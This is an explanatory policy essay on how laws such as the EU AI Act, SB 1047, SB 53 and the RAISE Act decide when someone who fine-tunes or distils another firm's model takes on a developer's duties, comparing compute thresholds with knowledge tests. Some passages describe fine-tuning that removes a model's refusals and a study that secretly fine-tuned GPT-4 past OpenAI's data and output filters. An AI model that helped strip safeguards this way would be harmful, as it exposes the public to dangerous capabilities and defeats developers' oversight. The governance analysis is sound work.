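# Rules versus standards for deciding when someone who modifies an AI model becomes regulated

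## What model modifiers are and how a law decides which ones it covers

A model modifier is a person or organisation that changes an AI model someone else developed. For example, a firm of twenty people that sells record-keeping software to hospitals might download a language model that its developer has published for anyone to use, train it further on 30,000 anonymised discharge letters, and sell hospitals a tool that drafts such letters for doctors to correct. A growing number of laws give AI developers duties such as documenting their models, testing them for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Whether the firm now has a developer's duties depends on the law's scope trigger, the condition that decides whether a person has any duties under that law.

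Whether the law covers a modifier has had financial consequences in the European Union since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The provider of such a model (the party that places it on the market and carries the main duties for it) now risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

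The hospital firm probably avoids that. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes a similar case in which a company does modest fine-tuning, the model's abilities and risks stay materially the same, and the training uses well under one third of the original model's training compute, the Commission's indicative threshold. That company takes on no duties as a model provider. It may still take on other duties, because *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out that changing a high-risk AI *system* (the finished product, not the model inside it) can also make a firm a provider. The dispute over modifiers is mostly about changes to models rather than systems.

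### What modifiers do to a model

An AI model of this kind is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the function computes. The original developer sets them in pretraining, in which a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well. Some developers then publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an interface, usually called an API.

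Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than its first training and often to bring out a particular ability. Continued pretraining repeats the method of the first training on a large new body of text, such as several million medical papers. In reinforcement learning, the modifier gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Distillation is training a second model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the original model's outputs. A modifier can also leave the weights unchanged and instead connect the model to a store of documents or add software that lets it use tools ("scaffolding").

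*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) arranges these techniques on a scale from light to heavy customisation, starting with prompts and settings, followed by document retrieval, fine-tuning and distillation. The scale is useful, but it ranks techniques by depth of intervention, which need not match how dangerous they are. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) counts 48 ways of adapting a trained model. It finds that people use "fine-tuning" for updating all the weights, for updating only some layers, and for training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. The AI Act contains no technical definition of the term. A law that used "fine-tuning" as its trigger would therefore leave many modifiers unsure whether it covered them.

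Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Suppose the hospital firm's model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The discharge letters come to perhaps 20 million tokens, so one pass over them takes about 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 750,000. The firm could repeat its training run a quarter of a million times before it reached a third of the original compute.

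### Why duties on original developers leave a gap

Legislators started with original developers because there are few of them, they have money, and they can act on the risks they find. But original developers' duties concern the model as they release it, and a modifier can change it afterwards. In an example from *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), an original developer trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier then trains it to stop refusing.

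The research that Williams and colleagues review suggests that this is cheap and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. It can also happen by accident, since one experiment they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety training. So the hospital firm, whose data contains only discharge letters, could unknowingly end up selling a model that answers requests the original would have refused.

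A modifier can also add abilities. The same article's main evidence for this comes from Davidson and colleagues, who measured each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much more training compute the original developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These are gains on benchmarks, and some come from scaffolding rather than training, so they do not translate directly into danger. They do show that a modifier with a small budget can substantially improve a model.

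The original developer can carry only part of the burden. It can test some likely modifications before release, and with a closed model it can restrict or monitor what customers do. But it cannot foresee every change, and once it has published the weights it has little control over what anyone does with them. Williams and colleagues also worry that if the law bound only original developers, one of them could evade it by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do.

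The case for regulating modifiers is weakest on evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce" and suggest that this is because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. They may be right, but for now the argument rests much more on what researchers have shown modifiers can do than on documented harm.

### Why covering every modifier is unattractive

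Giving every modifier a developer's duties would be difficult, first because there are so many modifiers. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main platform for sharing open models, counted more than 2 million public models in its spring survey, about half of them with fewer than 200 downloads ever. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba's own figure, reported in Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000. The number of modifiers regulated would therefore depend on what counts as a derivative.

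Many of these models are also several steps removed from the original. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on the platform. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants spread over five generations. About a third of all the models had no model card, the short document meant to describe a model and how it behaves, so someone at the fifth generation may have very little information about the model they are modifying.

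Complying with the law can also be expensive for a small modifier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. The hospital firm has twenty people and lacks the departments that a large laboratory has for this work. Williams and colleagues expect that such duties would drive some small modifiers out of the market, while others would ignore the law and count on the regulator being too busy to find them.

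Some duties would be impossible for a modifier to carry out. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model never holds the weights, because the original developers withhold them to protect their property, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes. The firm may also know little about how the model was trained or which safeguards the training put in place, so it may be unable to tell whether it has damaged those safeguards.

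These objections are strongest when the duties are heavy, so a law can reasonably cover more modifiers if their duties are light. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that modifiers re-check safety after any fine-tuning, however minor, but its minimum is a spot-check of key scenarios, which a small firm could manage. The Commission lets a modifier who becomes a provider document only the changes and the new training data.

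Williams and colleagues say a law would ideally cover only modifiers who have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or are sufficiently likely to have done so, and only where duties on them would meaningfully reduce that risk. Nobody can determine either condition directly from a model, so a workable trigger has to use something easier to observe and will sometimes misclassify modifiers.

### Rules and standards

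A bright-line rule, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", is a legal test whose content is fixed before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is a legal test whose content a court or regulator works out case by case, usually after people have acted.

The speed limit is over-inclusive because it covers cases the law has no reason to cover, such as a careful driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases the law has reason to cover, such as a driver doing 48 past a school in thick fog. A "reasonable speed" standard can in principle treat both drivers correctly, but neither knows for certain what speed is allowed until a police officer or a judge decides, and two judges may decide differently.

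*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same trade-off for the safety duties of leading AI developers, using the word "principles" for standards. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more resources to enforce. The paper emphasizes that the two lie on a spectrum, and the EU's approach to modifiers falls between them. The Commission has published a numerical threshold, but its guidelines are not legally binding, and it says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

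### What the test measures is a separate choice

People who argue about modifiers often run two decisions together. One is the form of the test, rule or standard. The other is what the test measures. There are three main candidates:

- A quantity test depends on the compute, data or money spent on the modification.
- A knowledge test depends on what the modifier knew or had reason to believe.
- A change test depends on how much the model's abilities or risks have changed, whatever the modifier knew.

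The confusion is understandable, because the standard examples come in pairs. When Williams and colleagues contrast "specific" with "general" criteria, their specific example is a fixed amount of compute, and their general one is whether the modifier has "reason to believe" that the change is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. A reader could easily conclude that numbers are sharp and knowledge is vague. But any of the three can take either form:

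| What the test measures | As a bright-line rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The modifier used more than a third of the original training compute | The modifier used "substantial" compute |
| Knowledge | The modifier has received a written warning from the original developer | The modifier had reason to believe that the change made the model dangerous |
| Change | The modified model scores above a set mark on a named test of hacking skill | The modified model is "significantly" more capable than the original |

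If someone objects to a knowledge test because firms cannot tell in advance whether it covers them, the objection is to the test's form, and a written-warning rule would meet it. More precise wording would do little to address the objection that firms will avoid learning anything, since a firm can also avoid reading written warnings.

"Knowledge" itself has several legal meanings, and a knowledge test reaches further or less far depending on which one it uses:

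- Actual knowledge is what a person in fact knows: an engineer at the hospital firm ran a safety test and read the bad result.
- Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person in that position would have known it: nobody ran the test, but a competent firm would have.
- Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, which courts may treat as knowledge: the engineer suspected a bad result and cancelled the test for that reason.

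### Three positions and five questions

Supporters of a quantity test want a line that a firm can check before it starts work and a regulator can check without determining anyone's state of mind. Those who prefer a knowledge test want duties to fall only on people who had reason to see the danger. A third group wants coverage to depend on the modified model itself, because that is what the public is exposed to, whatever it cost to make and whatever its maker understood. Combinations of these tests are also common. Hacker and Holweg, for example, combine a compute threshold with an assessment of the risks that the modification adds.

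Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence can at least partly settle.

1. Does the size of a modification predict its risk? A quantity test needs the answer to be yes, at least roughly.
2. Who should bear the cost of working out what the law covers? With a rule, most of that work falls on the legislator, once and in advance. With a standard, much of it falls on thousands of modifiers and, later, on the courts.
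3. Do people avoid learning what would bring them under the law? If they do, a knowledge test could discourage the safety testing that it depends on.
4. Can the law of wilful blindness stop deliberate ignorance? Defenders of knowledge tests need some answer to the previous problem, and this doctrine is the obvious one.
5. Do firms arrange their work to stay below a fixed line? A modifier who can split one large training run into several small ones, or switch to a technique that uses less compute, may escape a quantity test with the risk unchanged.

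## The case for a fixed amount of compute, data or money

A quantity test lets a firm find out what the law will require before it spends money on fine-tuning a model. The hospital firm knows how many weights its model has and how many tokens its discharge letters contain, so it can multiply the two and compare the result with the threshold. The answer does not depend on how the finished model behaves or on what a regulator later thinks the firm should have known.

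The European Commission's first argument is legal certainty, which its announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives as the aim of the guidelines. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* that certainty about scope would help everyone "from start-ups to major developers".

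Supporters also argue that a fixed number is easy to check. Training runs leave invoices and hardware logs, which a regulator can read without interviewing engineers or testing the model. Because the check is mechanical, two firms that do the same thing get the same result, regardless of which official handles the case or how good their lawyers are. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small modifiers without requiring the legislator to write an exemption or decide who deserves one.

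The argument for a fixed threshold is that, with hundreds of thousands of modified models in circulation, a rough test that everyone can apply does less damage than an accurate one that almost nobody can. This could be true even if compute is not a good measure of danger, and the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But the argument's strength depends on how rough the test is.

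### The Commission's one-third threshold

Under the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose AI model can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this by starting from the EU's general handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission concludes from this that a modifier should become a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

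The Commission gives three reasons for attaching duties at that point:

- A change this large may matter to authorities and to firms that build on the model, so someone should document it.
- A modification this large probably used a great deal of data, so the copyright duties have something to apply to.
- Where the original is a systemic-risk model, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would alter the risk.

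These are good reasons for regulating large modifications, but not for choosing a third over a tenth or a half. The guidelines base the figure on an "expectation" that a model modified with this much compute will have changed significantly, and they cite no experiment or set of cases. By contrast, for their other main threshold, the 10^23 FLOP above which a model presumptively counts as general-purpose, the annex works through the training compute of eight real models.

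The reasoning is fuller on why the threshold is relative. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, training on a given body of text takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times as many weights. A fixed threshold would therefore catch someone who trained a large model on a given dataset and miss someone who trained a small model on the same dataset. Dividing by the original compute removes the difference:

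(6 × N × D_modification) ÷ (6 × N × D_original) = D_modification ÷ D_original

In ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the number of weights cancels out of the compute comparison, so a modifier crosses the one-third threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The test treats models equally whatever their number of weights, as the European Commission says, but differently according to how much data their developers trained them on. Of the eight models in the Commission's annex, one has 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while another has 2.5 billion weights and was trained on 12 trillion. A modifier could train the first on 12 trillion further tokens before reaching the line, but the second on only 4 trillion. It is hard to see why the public would need protection from changes to the second model after a third as much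 further training.

### What follows from crossing the line

For most models the duties are modest. The modifier's technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only what it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the modifier releases the result under a genuinely free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and charges nothing, the documentation duties no longer apply, but the copyright duties still do.

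The modifier's duties are far heavier when the original is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier takes on the additional duties that apply to such models. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and report its compute to two significant figures. It can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that define a systemic-risk model, but it must show this itself, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards it has added are not grounds for exemption.

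Crossing the same fraction means a few pages of paperwork for one modifier and a laboratory's safety programme for another. A simple number is easier to justify in the first case, where wrongly regulating or wrongly exempting a modifier does little harm.

The threshold's legal status also makes it less certain. The Commission says it will base its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, but they are non-binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on the Act. The Commission's own documents also describe the threshold slightly differently. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion" for a significant change, which leaves open the possibility that a smaller modification might also qualify. The Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The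 law firm CMS calls the figure a rule of thumb and treats significant change as the core test. A firm far below the threshold can therefore be confident that the Commission will leave it alone, but it has no legal guarantee.

### The arithmetic for a large open model

Take a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training used

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

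and the line is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, which is already fifty times the hospital firm's dataset, uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is one 5,000th of the line. Even a company that continues pretraining on 100 billion tokens of medical or legal text reaches only a fiftieth of it.

The annex allows a second method, which suits a firm that rents hardware and does not want to count tokens:

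C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not the number of weights, as before), L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that peak the firm achieves. If a firm runs 64 chips for ten days, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak, it uses about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1% of the threshold.

A firm's estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in its best judgement. This margin matters near the threshold because the test divides one estimate by another. If the two are off by up to 30% in opposite directions, a firm that calculates its share as one third might really be anywhere between about 18% and 62%. But hardly any firms are near the threshold. For a firm whose share is one 5,000th, even a tenfold error would not change the result. This is the best practical argument for setting the threshold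 far above ordinary practice.

The same distance raises the objection that a test this lenient barely regulates modifiers at all. The European Commission largely accepts this, saying that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects modifiers' compute to grow. The objection matters only if modifications well below the threshold can be dangerous.

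### When the modifier cannot know the original compute

A relative test depends on how much compute the original developer used, and many developers do not publish that figure. A fixed test avoids this problem. The guidelines therefore provide a fixed fallback for a modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

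The two figures are a third of the minimum at which a model presumptively enters each class. Most models in a class used more than the minimum, so the fallback is normally the stricter test. For the 70-billion-weight model it is 63 times stricter:

| Modification of the 70-billion-weight model | Compute (FLOP) | Ordinary line (2.1 × 10^24) | Fallback line (3.3 × 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | Far below | Far below |
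| Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | Far below | Above |
| Continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | At the line | Far above |

The company in the middle row has a good reason to find out the true figure, because doing so frees it from a provider's duties. This is an advantage of the default, which penalises ignorance where a legal test could easily reward it. The hospital firm has no such incentive, since it is tens of thousands of times below even the fallback threshold. The incentive is reversed for some other models, because the Commission can treat a model as general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP, or designate one as a systemic-risk model below 10^25. For those models the fallback is more lenient than the ordinary test, so a modifier is better off not knowing the true figure.

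The phrase "cannot be expected to know" puts a standard of constructive knowledge inside a quantity test, because applying it requires judging what a reasonable person in the modifier's position would have found out. This is easy for a well-documented open model, since anyone can calculate the training compute from the published numbers of weights and training tokens. It is harder when the developer has published the weights but described the data only vaguely. The guidelines don't specify whether the modifier must then search for outside estimates or write to the developer and wait for a reply.

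A fixed threshold is also harder to apply when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, because the original developer keeps the weights and runs the training. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the customer has modified the model. Someone therefore has to decide case by case whether the customer is a modifier before the customer can compare its modification with any threshold.

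### Cursor's Composer models

The Commission predicted that some modifiers would eventually cross the threshold, and within about eight months one had, at least by its own compute figures. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In May it released Composer 2.5 on the same base. Cursor says only about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2 came from the base model, and the rest from its own training.

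If the base is one quarter of the total, Cursor's share is the other three quarters, or three times the base. The threshold is a third of the base, so Cursor's share is about nine times the threshold.

Which operations count is open to some dispute. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the European Commission's annex counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and a company's headline figure may include more. But Cursor's figure is nine times the threshold, so it would fall below only if more than eight ninths of its compute were excluded.

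Crossing the line would still not be enough to make Cursor a provider under the AI Act. Several other conditions must hold:

- Cursor must supply the model on the EU market in the course of business, under its own name. Building the model into an application that is available in the EU is sufficient, and charging for it is not necessary.
- It must have acted on its own account and not on Moonshot's behalf.
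- The modified model must be general-purpose. The guidelines treat code as a kind of text, so a coding model can qualify, but they exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Cursor could argue that programming is narrow. The argument looks weak for a model that has to follow instructions in ordinary language and plan work across many kinds of software.
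- The modification must have significantly changed the model. Nine times the indicative threshold is strong evidence of this but does not settle it.

Composer also shows how a modifier could bring a model into the systemic-risk class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to that class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the annex requires a developer who starts from existing weights to include the compute used to train them. If Cursor's total is four times the base model's, it exceeds 10^25 whenever the base used more than 2.5 × 10^24. Moonshot's published figures for the base, Kimi K2.5, are about 32 billion active weights per token and some 30 trillion tokens, which imply roughly 6 × 10^24. On those numbers, only the modified model exceeds the threshold, so the heavier duties could fall on the modifier alone.

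The episode mostly favors a quantity test. One public sentence about shares of compute was enough to place Cursor well over the threshold, without anyone testing the model or asking what its engineers believed. But outsiders had that information only because Cursor chose to disclose it, after users had noticed that the model came from Kimi. Comparing a figure with the threshold is easy, but when a company discloses nothing, a regulator has to demand the figure and then decide whether to believe it.

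### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now make such demands. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company.

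Attention has since focused on original developers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes an inquiry concerning OpenAI and Anthropic, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked both for further details by late November. None of these reports mentions a fine or a dispute over whether a modifier had become a provider. The Commission has not named the 30 companies, so a modifier may be among them, but nobody has yet tested the one-third threshold in public.

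The same newsletter summarises an open letter from several civil society groups and researchers that bears on the claim that compute is easy to verify. The signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. If the regulator cannot yet verify the compute used by a few very large laboratories, it probably cannot verify the compute used by thousands of modifiers, though it may not need to if nearly all of them are far below the threshold.

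As far as the public record shows, the threshold has not changed. In May 2026 the European Commission's page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 text. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems and extended some small-company exemptions to somewhat larger firms. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists these and other changes, but none to the test for modifiers.

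### Numerical triggers in American law

American legislators have mostly preferred absolute numbers. The best-known example for modifiers is California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become a developer in their own right if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute cost more than $10 million.

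For a model just above SB 1047's entry point, the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's threshold of one third. The two diverge for larger models. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^27 operations would have become a developer under SB 1047 at 3% of the original compute, whereas the Commission's threshold would still be a third. Below SB 1047's threshold, the modified copy would have remained a "derivative" for which the original developer had to take reasonable precautions. The threshold therefore determined whether the modifier or the original developer was responsible for the modified model.

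In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false reassurance, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

The federal government also used a compute threshold in an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. It used the amount of additional compute to decide how to treat closed models that a company had made by further training an open one. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, so the rule produced no evidence of how such a test works in practice.

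California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main surviving example of a fixed threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Even a number this precise leaves a question of interpretation, because the law does not say clearly whose compute to add up when a firm modifies someone else's model. It defines a developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the firm's own compute counts. But the law also says that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Read alone, that provision could cover a firm that adds a day's training to another company's very large model.

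The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The threshold for a model trained from scratch was $100 million. The distillation threshold was presumably lower because distillation can transfer much of an expensive model's ability for a fraction of the price. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

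### Counting data or money instead

A law could count the data directly. For ordinary fine-tuning, this would give much the same result as the one-third threshold, because the number of weights cancels out of the ratio. It would be easier to apply in the common case where a company fine-tunes a closed model through an API, since the company knows how much text it uploaded even if it doesn't know how many weights the model has. A fixed data threshold, such as 50 billion tokens, would need no information from the original developer and no fallback. It would also fit the copyright duties better, since these concern the training material rather than the compute used.

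Data is a worse measure when the model does not train on a fixed text. In reinforcement learning, a modifier may supply only a few thousand tasks, while the model generates billions of tokens attempting them. The count of supplied data would be almost zero, even though some of the most ambitious modifiers use this method. Repeated passes over the same text cause a smaller version of this problem, because ten passes take ten times the compute of one but add no data. The legislator would also have to decide whether to count text written by another model, and how to compare a token with an image. The European Commission prefers compute partly because it combines model size and the number of training examples in one figure.

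A threshold set in money has the advantage that every firm already keeps accounts, but the price of compute changes. Suppose a chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second rents for $2.50 an hour. Then 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $52 million, well above SB 1047's $10 million threshold, so coverage depends on the compute threshold. If the price fell to a sixth of that, the same training would cost under $9 million and the fine-tuner would not be covered, although the model would be the same. Firms also pay different prices for the same work, and some own their chips. SB 1047 therefore used average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which again makes the fixed number depend on a standard.

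A money test could capture the care that went into the data, if the law counted spending on more than computing. A company might pay specialists $2 million for 10,000 worked examples of a difficult laboratory technique, at $200 per example. Training on them would take almost no compute, and neither the Commission's threshold nor a count of tokens would reflect that spending.

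## The case for a test of what the modifier knew

A company that pays specialists $2 million for worked examples of a difficult laboratory technique, and then trains a model on them, uses very little compute but knows exactly what it is teaching the model. A knowledge test would base the company's duties on that knowledge, because a modifier with grounds to expect danger could have taken precautions.

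### The proposal by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung

The fullest version comes from Williams and colleagues, who offer it as a sketch for possible later use. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers, and would regulate modifiers directly only if modified models went on to cause enough harm. In that case, a regulator would ask three questions in order:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties. The aim is to stop modifiers from undermining existing regulation, not to extend it to other models.
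2. Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier has the same duties. This is a backstop for dangerous changes that leave the safeguards alone, such as training a model to find weaknesses in software.

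The second question could come with an exemption. If the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose unacceptable risk even without its safeguards, the law could ignore their removal.

For the third question, Williams and colleagues suggest three indicators that a regulator could publish:

- The original developer explicitly warned that the modification could create unacceptable risk.
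- The modified model is significantly more capable than the original on tasks used in high-risk domains.
- The modification used a substantial amount of compute.

The last indicator is the amount of compute the modifier used. Williams and colleagues would set the threshold "very high" at first, and their example is 10% of the compute threshold that brings original models under the law. For the EU's systemic-risk models, that would be 10% of 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24. This is stricter than the European Commission's one-third threshold, which is at least 3.3 × 10^24 for any model trained with more than 10^25. But under their proposal, a large amount of compute would only be evidence that the modifier had reason to expect danger.

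A modifier caught by the second or third question would have to register with the authority, stating which model it had modified, how, and what it intended to do with the result. It would also have to show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment.

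The modifier could meet the second duty by using the original developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The modifier would only have to explain why the argument still holds after the change. That is much less work than writing a new safety case, but it requires access to the original, which the developer may not have published.

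### Why the wording matters

The second question requires actual knowledge or intention. "Reasons to believe" is wider, but the article does not define its scope. It might cover only reasons the modifier already has, or also those the modifier would have found by taking reasonable care. American tort law has separate phrases for these. Someone with "reason to know" has facts from which a reasonable person would infer the truth, while someone who "should know" would have discovered it by taking reasonable care.

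Suppose a ten-person company fine-tunes a regulated open-weight model on 40,000 examples of how to plan chemical reactions, and sells the result to industrial chemists. The original model refused to explain how to make nerve agents. The new one explains it, because the training accidentally weakened the refusals. Whether the company has duties depends on the wording of the law and on what happened inside the company before release:

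| What happened at the company | Law says "knew" | Law says "had reason to know" | Law says "should have known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer tested the model and saw it answer | Duties | Duties | Duties |
| An engineer had read that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but did not think about this model | No duties | Probably duties | Duties |
| Nobody had read this, but a competent company would have | No duties | No duties | Duties |
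| Nobody in the field could have expected it | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The case in the third row is probably common among small modifiers. A legislator who writes "reasons to believe" without choosing between the last two columns leaves such cases to the courts.

The article also uses two levels of probability. Its general example of a knowledge test covers modifications that are "likely" to raise risk to an unacceptable level, while the detailed proposal covers modifications that "could have" done so. If the chemistry company thought there was a 3% chance that it had damaged the safeguards, it would meet the second test but not the first. Read literally, "could have" might cover almost anyone who fine-tunes a very capable model and has read the research on how easily safeguards degrade.

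### The arguments for a knowledge test

Most people think it fair to hold someone responsible for a danger they saw or could have seen, but not for one they couldn't have seen. A hospital firm that trains a model on discharge letters may use as much compute as someone who trains the same model to give weapons advice. A test based on compute treats the two alike, whereas a knowledge test can put duties on only the second. The second modifier would also struggle to claim a lack of notice, because original developers' terms of use typically forbid removing safeguards.

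This argument is strongest when the law punishes people. It is weaker for a duty such as registration, which governments routinely impose on people who have done nothing wrong.

A knowledge test can also cover changes that are small but dangerous. In an appendix to the preprint of their article, Williams and colleagues compare possible triggers and note that tests based on cost, compute and data all miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards. They also cite an experiment in which researchers secretly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4, through the company's own API, to act on harmful instructions. The researchers got past OpenAI's inspection of the training data and its filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who works to evade such checks knows what the change will do, even if the training costs no more than usual.

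The same test would cover safety researchers who remove a model's safeguards to study it, since they also act knowingly. They would have to register, but the proposal gives them a reasonable way to comply, because keeping the model in a restricted environment can count as dealing with the risk.

Some large changes, by contrast, are probably harmless. Suppose a group of publishers trains a regulated model on several trillion tokens of text in South Asian languages to improve its translation of them. The group might cross the one-third threshold without any particular reason to expect danger, and a pure knowledge test would not subject it to regulation. The version that Williams and colleagues propose might, because it treats substantial compute as an indicator of danger.

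They also expect general criteria to need fewer updates. If someone discovers how to get the same improvement with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold becomes too lenient until the legislature changes it. A test based on what modifiers have reason to believe adjusts as news of the discovery spreads, because more of them then have reason to expect danger. The indicators would still need revising, but a regulator can usually revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

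The remaining argument for a test of what the modifier knew is that it is harder to evade. The appendix calls cost, compute and data tests "somewhat gameable". A modifier can stop just below a threshold or split one training run into three, but it still has the same reasons to believe that the result is dangerous.

### Uncertainty and the modifier's own judgement

Williams and colleagues accept that general criteria leave people less certain whether the law covers them, and that their proposal makes the modifier responsible for judging whether a change may have created unacceptable risk. They consider the flexibility of general criteria necessary because there are many kinds of modification and the techniques change quickly.

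That may be right for a large company with a safety team, but it is a lot to ask of the hospital firm's twenty employees to decide what counts as an "unacceptable" risk when specialists disagree. Some firms would register unnecessarily to be safe, and others would persuade themselves they had nothing to worry about. The test could therefore burden cautious firms more than careless ones, even though its main attraction is fairness.

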